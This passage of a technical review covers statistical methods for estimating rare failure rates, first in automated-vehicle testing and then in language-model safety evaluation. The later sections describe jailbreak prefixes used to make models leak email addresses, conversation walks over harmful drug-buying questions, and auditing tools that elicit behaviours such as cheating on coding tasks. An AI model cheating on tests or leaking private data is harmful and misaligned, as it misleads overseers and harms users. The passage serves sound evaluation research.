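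Driving software built on neural networks has no such model to search. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, instead compute the score from the traffic rule itself. They write the rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. If the rule is that the car must always keep a safe distance, the score, called the robustness value, is the car's smallest margin over that distance at any moment. A negative value means a violation. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "eventually" takes the largest margin over time, and "not" reverses the sign. Their software updates the value at each time step and uses it to choose where to restart a run.

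The experiments used a simulated four-second lane change in which the only randomness was error in the car's perception of other vehicles. The splitting tests began with 250 runs and discarded 25 at each stage. The importance sampler used the cross-entropy method with a neural network as its proposal distribution and drew 250 runs in each of ten rounds. The figures are averages over five repetitions, and the reference value comes from 100,000 plain runs.

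| Rule broken | Reference | Splitting | 250 plain runs | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1×10⁻³ | 8.8×10⁻³ (± 6.2×10⁻³) | 1.2×10⁻² | 7.1×10⁻⁶ |
| Avoid unnecessary braking | 2.0×10⁻³ | 1.5×10⁻³ (± 2.1×10⁻³) | 0 | 7.6×10⁻²² |
| Preserve traffic flow | 3.6×10⁻³ | 4.7×10⁻³ (± 3.4×10⁻³) | 0 | 4.4×10⁻¹⁸ |
| Don't outpace the left lane | 4.8×10⁻⁵ | 3.5×10⁻⁴ (± 1.8×10⁻³) | 0 | 0 |

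The importance sampler performed badly. On the traffic-flow rule, it produced more failures as it learned, but its estimate of the failure rate fell, which suggests that it was sampling a few very unlikely failures and missing the common ones. The weights also had many factors, because there were random errors at each of 40 time steps.

The advantage over plain sampling is less convincing. Reaching a rate of 0.9% by discarding a tenth of the runs at each stage takes about 45 stages and 1,100 restarted runs, several times the 250 runs used for plain sampling. The same number of plain runs would have given a relative error of about 30% on the first rule, compared with nearly 70% for splitting if the ± figures are standard deviations. Only the last rule involves a very rare event, and the splitting estimate for it was seven times too high. Innes and Ramamoorthy report that on this rule the wrong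 discard rate often left all the runs with identical scores, so none could replace the others.

### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace the hard thresholds with a gradual penalty. Let d(x) be how far a run is from failure, with d = 0 for runs that fail. Stage k samples from the density

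p_k(x) = p(x) · exp(−β_k · d(x)) / Z_k

where β₀ = 0 and β_k rises from stage to stage. A larger β makes safe runs rarer without forbidding them. The failure rate is the product of the ratios Z_k/Z_{k−1}, multiplied by the fraction of failures in the last stage. Bridge sampling estimates each ratio from the runs of both neighbouring stages, and does so accurately when their distributions overlap.

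Because the penalty is smooth, the chain can use the gradient of d, which shows how to change the random choices to bring a run closer to failure. A normalising flow, trained at each stage, reshapes the space so that the chain moves more easily and neighbouring stages overlap more.

Sinha and colleagues gave each method the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000 per problem, and repeated each test ten times. The table shows typical relative errors, calculated from their mean-square errors.

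| System tested | Failure rate | Plain sampling | Adaptive splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing in gusty wind | 2.3×10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Small car climbing a hill | 1.6×10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| First racing agent | 2.5×10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Second racing agent | 9.5×10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

On the hill-climbing problem, splitting did worse than plain sampling because the failures lie in a thin, irregular region where its chains hardly move. Other researchers had formally verified the car's controller for starts from rest, but it occasionally failed when the car started with a tiny random speed.

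The method needs gradients, which many driving simulators don't provide. For the racing agents, Sinha and colleagues had to approximate the gradients with a separate statistical model. The method still found that the first agent had a very bad race more than twice as often as the second, although their average scores were almost identical, at 903 and 899.

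## Estimated crash rates of automated vehicles

Racing agents and rocket landings are test problems for the sampling methods. To estimate how often a car would crash in traffic, researchers also need a realistic p, meaning a model of how other people drive. Several groups have built such models from recordings of real roads and used importance weights to estimate failure rates down to about one in six million runs.

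### Highway driving on Interstate 80

O'Kelly and colleagues took part of their p from data and chose the rest themselves. They trained neural networks to imitate the drivers in videos of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. They then fitted a normal distribution to the final layers of these networks, so each draw gives a slightly different driving style. They picked plausible distributions for the starting positions, angles and speeds. Each run put the car under test among five others on about two kilometres of the same road.

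The researchers then used the cross-entropy method to search for a proposal distribution over roughly 500 random choices. They kept the weights stable and the driving human-like by limiting how far each distribution could move. Under the resulting proposal, other cars box in the car under test, and the cars behind it drive about 20% faster.

The failure score was the smallest time to collision. The researchers measured it from the centre of the car and stopped the run on contact, so sideswipes gave lower values than front or rear collisions. The results are therefore not crash rates. For a car that relied mainly on lidar (laser range-finding), they were as follows, in failures per 100,000 runs with standard errors:

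| Threshold | 1.3 million plain runs | 100,000 weighted runs | 100,000 plain runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 seconds | 1.24 ± 0.31 | 1.98 ± 0.89 | 2.0 ± 1.4 |
| 0.15 seconds | 8.1 ± 0.8 | 6.6 ± 1.5 | 10.0 ± 3.2 |
| 0.19 seconds | 133 ± 3 | 108 ± 10 | 132 ± 12 |
| 0.20 seconds | 186 ± 4 | 164 ± 14 | 185 ± 14 |

Judging by the standard errors, plain sampling would need about 2.5 times as many runs to match the weighted estimate at 0.14 seconds, and 4.4 times as many at 0.15. At 0.20 seconds, weighting saves no runs. O'Kelly and colleagues report variance reductions of 2 to 16 times for this car, depending on the threshold. Their headline figure of 2 to 20 times is the increase in the number of dangerous runs under the proposal, and a larger number of them doesn't guarantee a more precise estimate.

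The comparison also leaves out the 500,000 runs used to learn the proposal (100 rounds of 5,000). If plain sampling had used those runs as well as the other 100,000, its standard error at the lowest threshold would have been about 0.45, half that of the weighted estimate. Learning a proposal with this many runs is worthwhile only if the tester can reuse it, for instance on the next version of the software.

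For a second car, which steered by camera, learning took only 20,000 runs, and the proposal produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs as p. But the weighted estimates were lower than the plain ones at all four thresholds, based on 50,000 weighted runs. At 0.24 seconds, the weighted rate was 19 per 100,000 and the plain rate was 43, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. The lidar car shows a gap of the same size and direction at 0.19 seconds. Missed failures would produce this pattern, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because estimates at neighbouring thresholds share the same runs.

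Simpler scenarios have allowed much larger speedups. According to *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020), an earlier study of lane changes used the cross-entropy method to make testing 2,000 to 20,000 times faster. O'Kelly and colleagues describe the earlier lane-change and car-following work as two-dimensional.

### Changing one driver at a critical moment

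In a few minutes of traffic, the drivers around a car make thousands of small choices. If an importance sampling proposal changes the probabilities of all of them, a handful of simulation runs end up with nearly all the total weight.

In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) avoid this by changing very few of the other drivers' choices. Most crashes involve one or two vehicles and develop within seconds, so the other drivers can behave normally almost all the time.

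Their p comes from instrumented cars in Michigan, with 186 million data points from highway driving in dry daylight. For each simulated car, the software looks up what recorded drivers did in a similar position. It then draws one of 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to either side, or one of 31 accelerations. The proposal differs from p in one respect. At each one-second step, the software does the following:

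1. For every nearby car and every manoeuvre, it multiplies the manoeuvre's probability under p by an estimate of the chance that it would cause a crash. The estimate comes from a simple stand-in for the car under test, because the tester can't see inside the real driving software.
2. If all these products are zero, every driver follows p.
3. Otherwise, it picks the car with the largest total. With probability ε that car still follows p. With probability 1−ε it draws a manoeuvre in proportion to the products from step 1.

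*Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) writes this kind of proposal as q(x) = q(x_c) · p(x_−c), where x_c stands for the critical choices and x_−c for all the others. The second factor cancels, so the importance weight is

p(x)/q(x) = ∏ p(uₜ | sₜ) / q(uₜ | sₜ), over the critical moments only

where uₜ is the manoeuvre of the chosen car and sₜ is the traffic situation.

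Suppose a car in the next lane cuts in with probability 0.001 under p, and cutting in is its only dangerous manoeuvre. With ε = 0.5, the proposal makes it cut in with probability 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 = 0.5005. The weight is multiplied by 0.001/0.5005, or about 0.002, if the car cuts in, and by 0.999/0.4995 = 2 if it stays in its lane. A mistake in the stand-in model makes the proposal less efficient, but every manoeuvre that p allows remains possible as long as ε is above zero.

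Each test run covered 400 metres. In runs with the first of two driving models, the proposal was used about 1.6 times per run on average, while nearby cars made about 95 manoeuvres. Most weights therefore contained only one or two factors other than 1.

The first model used standard traffic equations, and the second was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. Feng and colleagues estimated that the first would drive 513,000 miles between crashes and the second 1.54 million, compared with 479,000 for human drivers on US highways. For the second model, 4.6% of the runs under the proposal ended in a crash. Its true crash rate was about 1.6×10⁻⁷ per run, so the average crash had a weight of about 3.5×10⁻⁶.

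### Learning when to interfere

If ε is fixed, the weight can become very large on longer journeys. When ε is 0.5, the weight doubles at every critical moment when the chosen driver does nothing dangerous. At the rate of interference in the 400-metre tests, a 25-kilometre trip has about a hundred such moments, so the weight could reach 2¹⁰⁰.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to set the probability of interference separately at each moment. The reward for a training run is

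r(x) = −1[x ∈ F] · (p(x)/q(x)) · (p(x)/q_b(x))

where q is the proposal under training and q_b is a fixed distribution that supplies the training runs. Averaging over runs from q_b gives −∫_F p(x)²/q(x) dx. Apart from the sign, this is the integral in the variance of the weighted estimate, so raising the average reward lowers the variance.

Crashes are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. The researchers therefore trained only on time steps when a nearby car posed a danger. In the 400-metre tests on a two-lane highway, this excluded 99.8% of all time steps. The researchers also tried drawing the training runs from the current proposal distribution instead of a fixed one. This made crashes much more common during training, but the finished proposal underestimated the crash rate.

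The table shows how many test runs each study needed for a 90% interval of plus or minus 30%. The counts leave out training.

| Test | Plain sampling | With weights | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021: first model, 400 m of highway | 44 million | 87,400 | 500 times |
| 2021: second model, 400 m of highway | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 times |
| 2023: two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
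| 2023: three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| 2023: German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| 2023: real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| 2023: real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

Feng and colleagues checked the two-lane result against 234 million plain runs in the same simulator. Those runs contained only about 37 crashes, a rate of 1.58×10⁻⁷ per run, so the rate estimated from them has a relative error of 16%. The two estimates agreed, but the comparison was too imprecise to reveal a bias of 10 or 20%, and it is even less precise for individual types of crash.

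The largest reductions in test runs are the least certain. On the test tracks, a real Lincoln ran the open-source driving software Autoware and reacted to virtual cars that the researchers added to its sensor data. The researchers could not run 21 million laps as a check, so the evidence that 117 runs were enough comes from the spread of results across those same runs. An estimate can look just as precise when the proposal distribution misses a region of failures. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) also warns that importance sampling may not give an accurate estimate when the number of tests is strictly limited.

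### A crash rate for Autoware

The same research group at the University of Michigan has since turned the method into a proposed safety test for outside assessors. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to a newer version of Autoware. The car drove laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track, which has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. They estimated 3.01×10⁻³ crashes per mile, about a thousand times the human rate.

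Recorded driving contains too few mistakes to produce realistic crashes, so the researchers added mistakes to p, as *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes. At each time step, every simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers scale the probability of each kind of error, rerun the simulation, and repeat until the mix of crashes matches real statistics.

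After this adjustment, simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, while the real rate in Michigan was 3.00. A close match was to be expected because Liu and colleagues had adjusted the error rates to fit crash statistics, but they present it as confirmation that the simulation is realistic. The match also provides little evidence about whether simulated drivers behave realistically around an automated car, which may brake when a human would not.

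The Autoware result is also a weak test of importance sampling, because the car crashed so often. Plain sampling would need about 10,000 miles, or 330 hours of driving at the 30 mph speed limit, to produce thirty crashes, enough for the precision in the table above. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the study, reports that the weighted test took about 3,500 laps and 936 hours of computing. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, the rate reported for Waymo, thirty crashes would take over 23 million miles, which would make plain sampling impractical.

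The test was more useful for finding faults. In one small roundabout, Autoware sometimes replanned its path around an entering car and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position, so a fixed list of scenarios would probably have missed it. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

Liu and colleagues also tested Autoware on 14 fixed scenarios, similar to a human driving test, in which it had to avoid every collision. It passed six in both the 2025 and 2026 versions of the study, but not the same six. In 2025 it passed the left turn across traffic but failed when another car cut in, and in 2026 it did the opposite. The number of cases also changed in some scenarios, including these two. Both versions reported the same crash rate.

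### Bounding probabilities with Scenic

Researchers have also used Scenic programs to bound failure probabilities with proofs instead of importance weights. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) divides a system into components and gives each one a contract, which consists of an assumption and a guarantee. For example, the assumption might be that the air is free of rain and snow, and the guarantee that the laser sensor measures distance to within a given error. A run satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption doesn't.

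There are three ways to support a contract:

- **Testing.** Scenic samples a fixed number of independent runs, and the one-sided Clopper-Pearson method gives a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds.
- **Proof.** A user proves that the contract always holds, and the proof checker Lean verifies the argument.
- **Assumption.** A user states a probability and a confidence level, perhaps from a manufacturer's specification.

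If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, because in the worst case their failures never coincide. If the evidence for the two bounds is independent, with confidence c₁ and c₂, the combined bound has confidence c₁c₂.

ScenicProver's first case study is an automatic emergency brake that must keep a car from getting too close to the one ahead. The brake uses the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar is guaranteed to be accurate when the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser is guaranteed to be accurate in clear air. When both conditions hold, at least two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate even if the camera's reading is wrong. Both conditions hold in 35% of the scenes that the Scenic program generates, so ScenicProver runs its simulations on the other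 65%.

Eight hours of testing showed, with 99.8% confidence, that the system kept its distance with probability at least 94.59%. Testing the whole system without the sensor guarantees gave a lower bound of 91.55%. Vin and colleagues report that 15 minutes of testing with the guarantees produced a stronger result than eight hours without them. Skipping 35% of the simulations would increase the number of runs by only about half, so the assumed guarantees probably account for much of the improvement. The result also assumes that full braking slows the car as specified at least 99% of the time.

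The source of the gain is clearer in the second case study, a drone flying along a wall in wind. Proofs and assumptions covered 53% of the scenes. After eight hours, the lower bound was 99.81%, compared with 99.61% for testing alone, both at 99.9% confidence. These figures match what tests with no failures would give. At this confidence, n runs without a failure put an upper bound of about 6.9/n on the failure rate, so the two results correspond to about 3,600 and 1,800 runs. The AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes, whereas a person took a long time to write the proofs for the emergency brake.

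Halving the number of simulations still leaves too many to bound very small failure rates. Bounding the drone's rate at one in a million would take 6.9 million runs without a failure, over three million of them simulated. Importance weights could reduce this number much further, but ScenicProver samples directly from the program without them. The Michigan researchers and O'Kelly and colleagues use weights, but they define p with their own traffic models rather than a Scenic program. Adding weights to ScenicProver would require a different confidence bound, since the Clopper-Pearson method assumes that every run counts equally.

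### Checks against real crashes

If a weighted estimate agrees with plain sampling in the same simulator, the weights are right, but p could still be wrong because both estimates use the same p.

Feng and colleagues compared their 2021 simulated traffic with recorded traffic and found similar speeds and gaps between cars. The comparison used about 20,000 kilometres of simulated driving, while human drivers go about 770,000 kilometres between highway crashes. A match in ordinary speeds and gaps is little evidence that the model reproduces the rare behaviour that causes crashes. The model also left some of that behaviour out, since simulated drivers never braked harder than 4 metres per second squared, about half of what a car can do in an emergency stop on a dry road. Importance weighting cannot correct this omission, because harder braking has zero probability under p.

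Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* that few traffic simulators fitted to ordinary driving give crash rates of even the right order of magnitude. They blame the common assumption that drivers' accelerations are normally distributed around their expected values. In their data, accelerations more than five standard deviations from the expected value were on average 71,000 times as common as a normal distribution predicts.

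That ratio probably exaggerates the effect of the distribution's shape. A normal variable is more than five standard deviations from its mean about six times in ten million, so the ratio implies that about 4% of observed accelerations were that extreme, which is the most that any distribution can have beyond five of its own standard deviations. At least part of the gap therefore seems to come from underestimating the ordinary spread of accelerations.

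Chen and colleagues propose a distribution with a much heavier tail, in which the probability of a deviation larger than σ is

δ(σ) = (1 + σ/a)^(1/k), with a > 0 and k < 0

It predicted these extreme deviations at close to their observed frequency. In simulation, it produced crash rates consistent with real statistics without later correction. This is better evidence than a match obtained by adjusting error rates to crash data, because the crash statistics were not used to fit the distribution. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) instead uses records of real crashes to guide the simulated drivers, because existing simulators distort both how drivers behave and how often each situation occurs.

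All of these comparisons concern human drivers. Checking an estimate for an automated car would require comparing a particular software version's simulated crash rate with that version's record on the road. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles contain enough crashes for such a test, but outsiders would also need the simulated estimate. Liu and colleagues reviewed what Waymo, Cruise and Aurora had published about their safety testing and found that most details of the procedures were not public.

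## Languages for distributions over prompts and conversations

A scenario program for a language model has to produce text instead of traffic. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming language for this. A Lumos program stores questions or facts as nodes of a graph, picks some at random, and turns them into a prompt or a conversation.

### A three-question conversation

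The program below, shortened from one of their examples, estimates how often a model stays safe throughout a conversation about buying illegal drugs. The set `N` holds seven questions, such as how to find dealers or which payment methods are untraceable. Eight links connect questions with similar meanings.

```
estimateProb 0.05 1000 "Clopper-Pearson":
    a := sample(meas(N))
    b := sample(meas(NB(a)))
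    c := sample(meas({v | v in NB(b) and not (v = a)}))
    chat := a.L[0];              r1 := L(chat)
    chat := chat + r1 + b.L[0];  r2 := L(chat)
    chat := chat + r2 + c.L[0];  r3 := L(chat)
toEstimate(J_safe({r1, r2, r3}) = 1)
```

The function `meas` gives every item in a set a weight, and `sample` draws one item with probability equal to its share of the total weight. The first question can be any of the seven. The second comes from the neighbours of the first, `NB(a)`, and the third from the other neighbours of the second. `a.L[0]` is the text stored at node `a`, and `L(...)` sends text to the model under test, along with the whole conversation so far. `J_safe` is the judge. The first line repeats this 1,000 times and computes a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability that a conversation is safe.

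Other programs fill in a template. One draws a drug and two diseases from a medical database and generates a question asking which drug treats the first disease but is dangerous for patients with the second.

Chaudhary and colleagues require every outside tool to keep no memory between runs and to stay the same throughout the test, so that the runs are independent and identically distributed. The second condition fails if a company updates the model used as the judge partway through the test.

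The tester supplies the weights through `meas`, a function separate from the program, so two testers can run the same Lumos program and measure failure rates under different target distributions. If `meas` returns zero for every item, `sample` chooses uniformly, so a mistake in the weights can change p without an error message.

A second version of the program chooses the next question based on the model's response. Each question has a score for its similarity to a harmful request. The next question must have a higher score if the model complied and a lower score if it refused. With these seven questions and equal weights, this rule often leaves no question to ask. This would happen in 43% of conversations with a model that always refused and 36% with a model that always complied. The language defines `sample` to fail with an error in this case. A Python version of the test, written by Anthropic's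 model Claude, instead ends the conversation early and counts it. Discarding these conversations would make p depend on the model under test, the same problem that temporal constraints cause in Scenic.

### Earlier certificates

Lumos generalises four earlier tests, which their developers call certificates because each produces a bound with a stated confidence. The fairness certificate puts a random jailbreak in front of two prompts that differ only in, for example, a person's gender, and checks whether the replies differ in meaning. The reading-comprehension certificate asks multiple-choice questions built from linked facts in a database. For conversations, *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) introduced the random walk over harmful questions that the program above reproduces. *Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary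 and Singh, 2025) tested whether an AI agent picks the right tool from a large pool. The conference version, *Certifying Robustness of Agent Tool-Selection Under Adversarial Attacks*, describes an attacker who adds tools with misleading descriptions and refines them after seeing the agent's choices.

Chaudhary and colleagues rewrote the first three as Lumos programs. Claude could also write correct programs from English descriptions, some of which the researchers had revised up to three times. The programs were about half as long as Python versions, but they leave `meas` undefined, so a person still has to choose the probabilities.

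### Driving questions in the rain

One new set of programs tests models that answer questions about images. Lumos selects what lies ahead of a car and passes a short command to Scenic, which sets up a matching scene in CARLA. The model then answers a question about an image of the scene. Chaudhary and colleagues tested two small open models, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, with 200 samples per program. The table gives 95% intervals for the share of correct answers.

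| Question | Model | Clear noon | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Does the car need to stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Is a building in the way? | Llava | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

Chaudhary and colleagues emphasise that Qwen2-VL gave wrong and unsafe answers about right turns in rain at least 90% of the time. "Unsafe" is harder to justify than "wrong", because the road was always clear. The correct answer was therefore always yes, and every wrong answer was too cautious. In one example, the model advised against turning because visibility was poor.

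The question about stopping is closer to a safety test, because a barrier blocks the road in about half the pictures. Both models did better on it in rain than in clear weather. At noon, Llava scored worse than it would have by always giving the same answer. But the score counts a missed barrier and a needless stop as equal errors, so the interval doesn't show how often a model would have driven into something.

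### Leaked email addresses

The other new programs test privacy. Each puts a random mixture of jailbreak instructions before a passage from the emails of the energy company Enron, then asks a model to continue the passage with a person's address. Chaudhary and colleagues used ten passages with 50 random prefixes each. They used a tool called Beaver to compute lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model leaks the address, rather than collecting replies. They then combined the bounds with the empirical Bernstein method, which gives intervals for averages of numbers between 0 and 1.

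They report that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private addresses under adversarial prompts. This figure is an average over ten passages. For three of them, the chance of a leak was at least 79%, which is the highest lower bound the test could produce because the margin of error with only 50 prefixes is at least 21 percentage points. For the other seven, the results were consistent with no leaks.

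The jailbreaks don't explain the 24% either, because the figure was the same without them. For the other model, Llama-3.2-3B, adding the jailbreaks raised the lower bound from zero to 10%.

When the researchers instead drew one reply per prompt with the models' default settings, the interval for leaks was only 1% to 6% for both models. Beaver covers everything a model could write, while the default settings change how likely each reply is. The method of choosing words is therefore part of p, and the lower interval is closer to what a user would see.

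### Comparison with Scenic

| | Scenic | Lumos |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A scene and a policy for the scripted agents | A prompt or a conversation |
| Random choices | Continuous ranges and discrete options | Weighted draws from finite sets |
| Constraints | Reject the whole scene and try again | Remove unsuitable items before each draw |
| Change over time | Behaviours act at every time step | Later questions can depend on earlier replies |
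| Source of hidden probabilities | Defaults in the simulator's library | The separate `meas` function |
| Judge and confidence interval | Outside the language | Part of every program |

How a language treats constraints matters most for importance sampling. A program in Scenic's style would draw three questions independently and then require each to be linked to the next, with no repeats. Of the 343 possible draws, 22 meet this requirement, so the normalising constant Z is 6.4% and each of the 22 paths has probability 1/22.

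Lumos instead removes the unsuitable questions before each draw and rescales the remaining weights, so there is no overall constant to estimate. This gives a slightly different distribution. With equal weights, a path has probability 1/14, 1/21 or 1/28, depending on how many neighbours its questions have.

### Adding importance weights

All the certificates sample directly from p. For a safety-trained model, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this typically gives a Clopper-Pearson lower bound of zero on the rate of harmful replies. Lumos has no command for oversampling rare failures, but a tester could add one, because the probability of a path is a product of known factors:

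p(a, b, c) = p(a) · p(b | a) · p(c | a, b)

Take the path that begins with how to acquire illegal drugs, moves on to finding dealers, and ends with paying in cryptocurrency. The first question is one of seven. It has two neighbours, and the second question has two left after excluding the first. With equal weights,

p = 1/7 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/28

Suppose the proposal gives the first question a weight of 6 at the start, against 1 for each of the others. In later draws, it gives the questions about dealers and cryptocurrency a weight of 4 and the rest a weight of 1. Then

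q = 6/12 × 4/5 × 4/5 = 0.32

and the importance weight is (1/28)/0.32, or about 0.11. The probabilities of the model's replies are the same under both programs, so they cancel. This also works when the next question depends on the last reply, provided that the tester records which set each question came from.

If only this path produces harmful replies, and does so in 1% of the conversations that follow it, the true failure rate is 0.036%. A test of 1,000 conversations drawn by plain sampling would find no harmful replies 70% of the time. Estimating the rate to within a relative error of 10% would take about 280,000 conversations with plain sampling and 31,000 with the proposal.

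The reduction could be much larger in bigger graphs, such as the question graphs for the conversation certificate, which have thousands of nodes. With 2,000 questions and ten neighbours each, a single path has a probability of one in 180,000. The cross-entropy method could shift the weights towards questions that have led to bad replies. But if a model fails once in a million conversations whatever the questions are, changing the questions doesn't help.

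Several paths can produce the same prompt. In the fairness program, two optional jailbreak instructions appear in random order, and a blank node stands for leaving one out. A prompt with only the first instruction can come from "instruction, blank" or "blank, instruction". If each instruction appears with probability 0.1, each path has probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045, and the prompt's probability is the sum of the two, 0.09.

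A tester can compute the weight from either the two path probabilities or the two prompt probabilities, and both give an unbiased estimate. Prompt probabilities usually give a lower variance, because identical prompts then have identical weights. Mixing the two kinds is a mistake, because dividing the prompt's probability under p by the path's probability under q would double this prompt's average contribution.

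As with ScenicProver, adding weights would require a different confidence interval. Lumos already includes the Bernstein method. No path in the seven-question example has a weight above 4.3, so the tester could divide the weighted results by 4.3 to bring them between 0 and 1, then apply that method. With 1,000 conversations, however, the margin would be at least four percentage points, more than a hundred times the failure rate, so weighted tests of this size need a method that gives a narrower interval.

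Angell and colleagues note that extending importance sampling to whole conversations requires a model of how users respond. A Lumos program provides a simple model in which users move between similar questions. The resulting failure rate applies to these simulated users, so its relevance to deployment depends on how closely they resemble real ones.

### Languages for building applications

Prompt-programming languages such as DSPy help developers build applications from several language-model calls, usually without stating any probabilities. *PPDL* (Mandel, Baudart and colleagues, 2026) adds probabilities. In its language, every call to a model is a random draw, and a command called `factor` raises or lowers the weight of a run, for instance when a checker finds errors in generated code. The software runs the program several times and returns a weighted distribution of answers. In one example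 with five runs, three produced the same incorrect function, but the weights put 99.99% of the probability on a correct function that appeared once.

PPDL is designed to get better answers, so its weights reflect how good a run looks, not how often it would occur in use. A tester could still use it to estimate a failure rate by drawing prompts from a proposal q and passing the logarithm of p/q to `factor`. Because PPDL divides by the total weight, the estimate would be self-normalised, and q would have to cover safe prompts as well as dangerous ones.

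### Scenarios written by language models

Language models now write the scenarios for many safety tests. In Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, an auditor model plays the user and simulates any tools, and a judge model scores the transcript. The default test in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) runs each of 181 short instructions with two auditors, giving 362 transcripts for each model tested. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on how many instructions could provoke each behaviour, which is largely arbitrary.

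*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool that measures one chosen behaviour. One model studies a description of the behaviour, writes scenarios designed to provoke it, and acts them out. A judge then scores each rollout from 1 to 10, and the "elicitation rate" is the share of rollouts that score at least 7. A rollout can continue until the model misbehaves or the turns run out, so the elicitation rate differs from a failure rate, though it looks like one. Gupta and colleagues say they generally don't know how common the behaviours really are.

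Changing the scenario writer can change the result greatly. In *ANCHOR* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.0 for harm and risk with Petri and 82.1 with a specially trained auditor that worked with real command-line tools. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) kept Petri but gave its auditor extra material, with about 20 audits per condition. A sample codebase lowered one average score for cheating on coding tasks from 4.8 to 1.3 out of 10. Records of the model's earlier behaviour on a related test raised another from 1.7 to 6.1, and the test's abstract alone produced most of this increase.

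Importance weights can't convert these scores into deployment rates, mainly because they require p, the probability that real users create the same situation, which is unknown. The proposal probability q exists in principle, since a language model assigns a probability to every word it writes. But computing q for a given message would mean summing over all the hidden plans and reasoning that could have led to the same words, as with the two paths to one prompt.

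Making the scenarios more realistic doesn't supply that number. Petri 3.0, which dates from May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*), has an add-on that uses the instructions and software of a real deployment. Anthropic designed it to make tests harder for models to recognise, but the auditor still decides what happens. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a method in which an auditor continues recorded coding sessions. The opening comes from real use, but the auditor's later messages still have no known probability under p.

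## Failures triggered by rare prompts

Other researchers have used simpler or more artificial prompt distributions than those of Lumos and tried to estimate much smaller failure rates. Several of them make the model always pick its most likely next word, so that the prompt is the only source of randomness.

### A token that almost never appears

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave the problem its first formal statement for language models. The tester has a model M, a distribution p over inputs and a yes-or-no property C of the output, and wants

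μ = P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from p

when μ is too small for plain sampling. In their experiments, C asks whether the model's next token is one particular target. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and here it always outputs the token with the highest one.

The models were small transformers, the standard type of neural network for text, with one, two or four layers. The inputs were strings of 21 to 34 independently drawn tokens from eight distributions. One distribution consisted of "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution to find target tokens that it produced at rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could then use about 65,536 model runs, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these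 tokens even once.

Their first importance sampler changes the probability of each input token separately. For position i,

q_i(x_i) ∝ p_i(x_i) · exp(s_i(x_i)/T)

where s_i(x_i) estimates, from the model's gradient, how much the token x_i raises the target's logit. The constant T controls how strongly the proposal favours such tokens. If a token has probability 1% under p and s_i/T is 2, while all other tokens score zero, the proposal draws it 6.9% of the time. The importance weight of an input is the product of p_i/q_i over all positions. The software updates the scores after every 256 runs, but gives every batch equal weight whatever it finds, so the estimate remains unbiased.

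This proposal can't represent combinations. If the target appears only when the last two input tokens match, no single token is dangerous by itself. The second importance sampler therefore scores the whole input by the target's logit, M_t(x):

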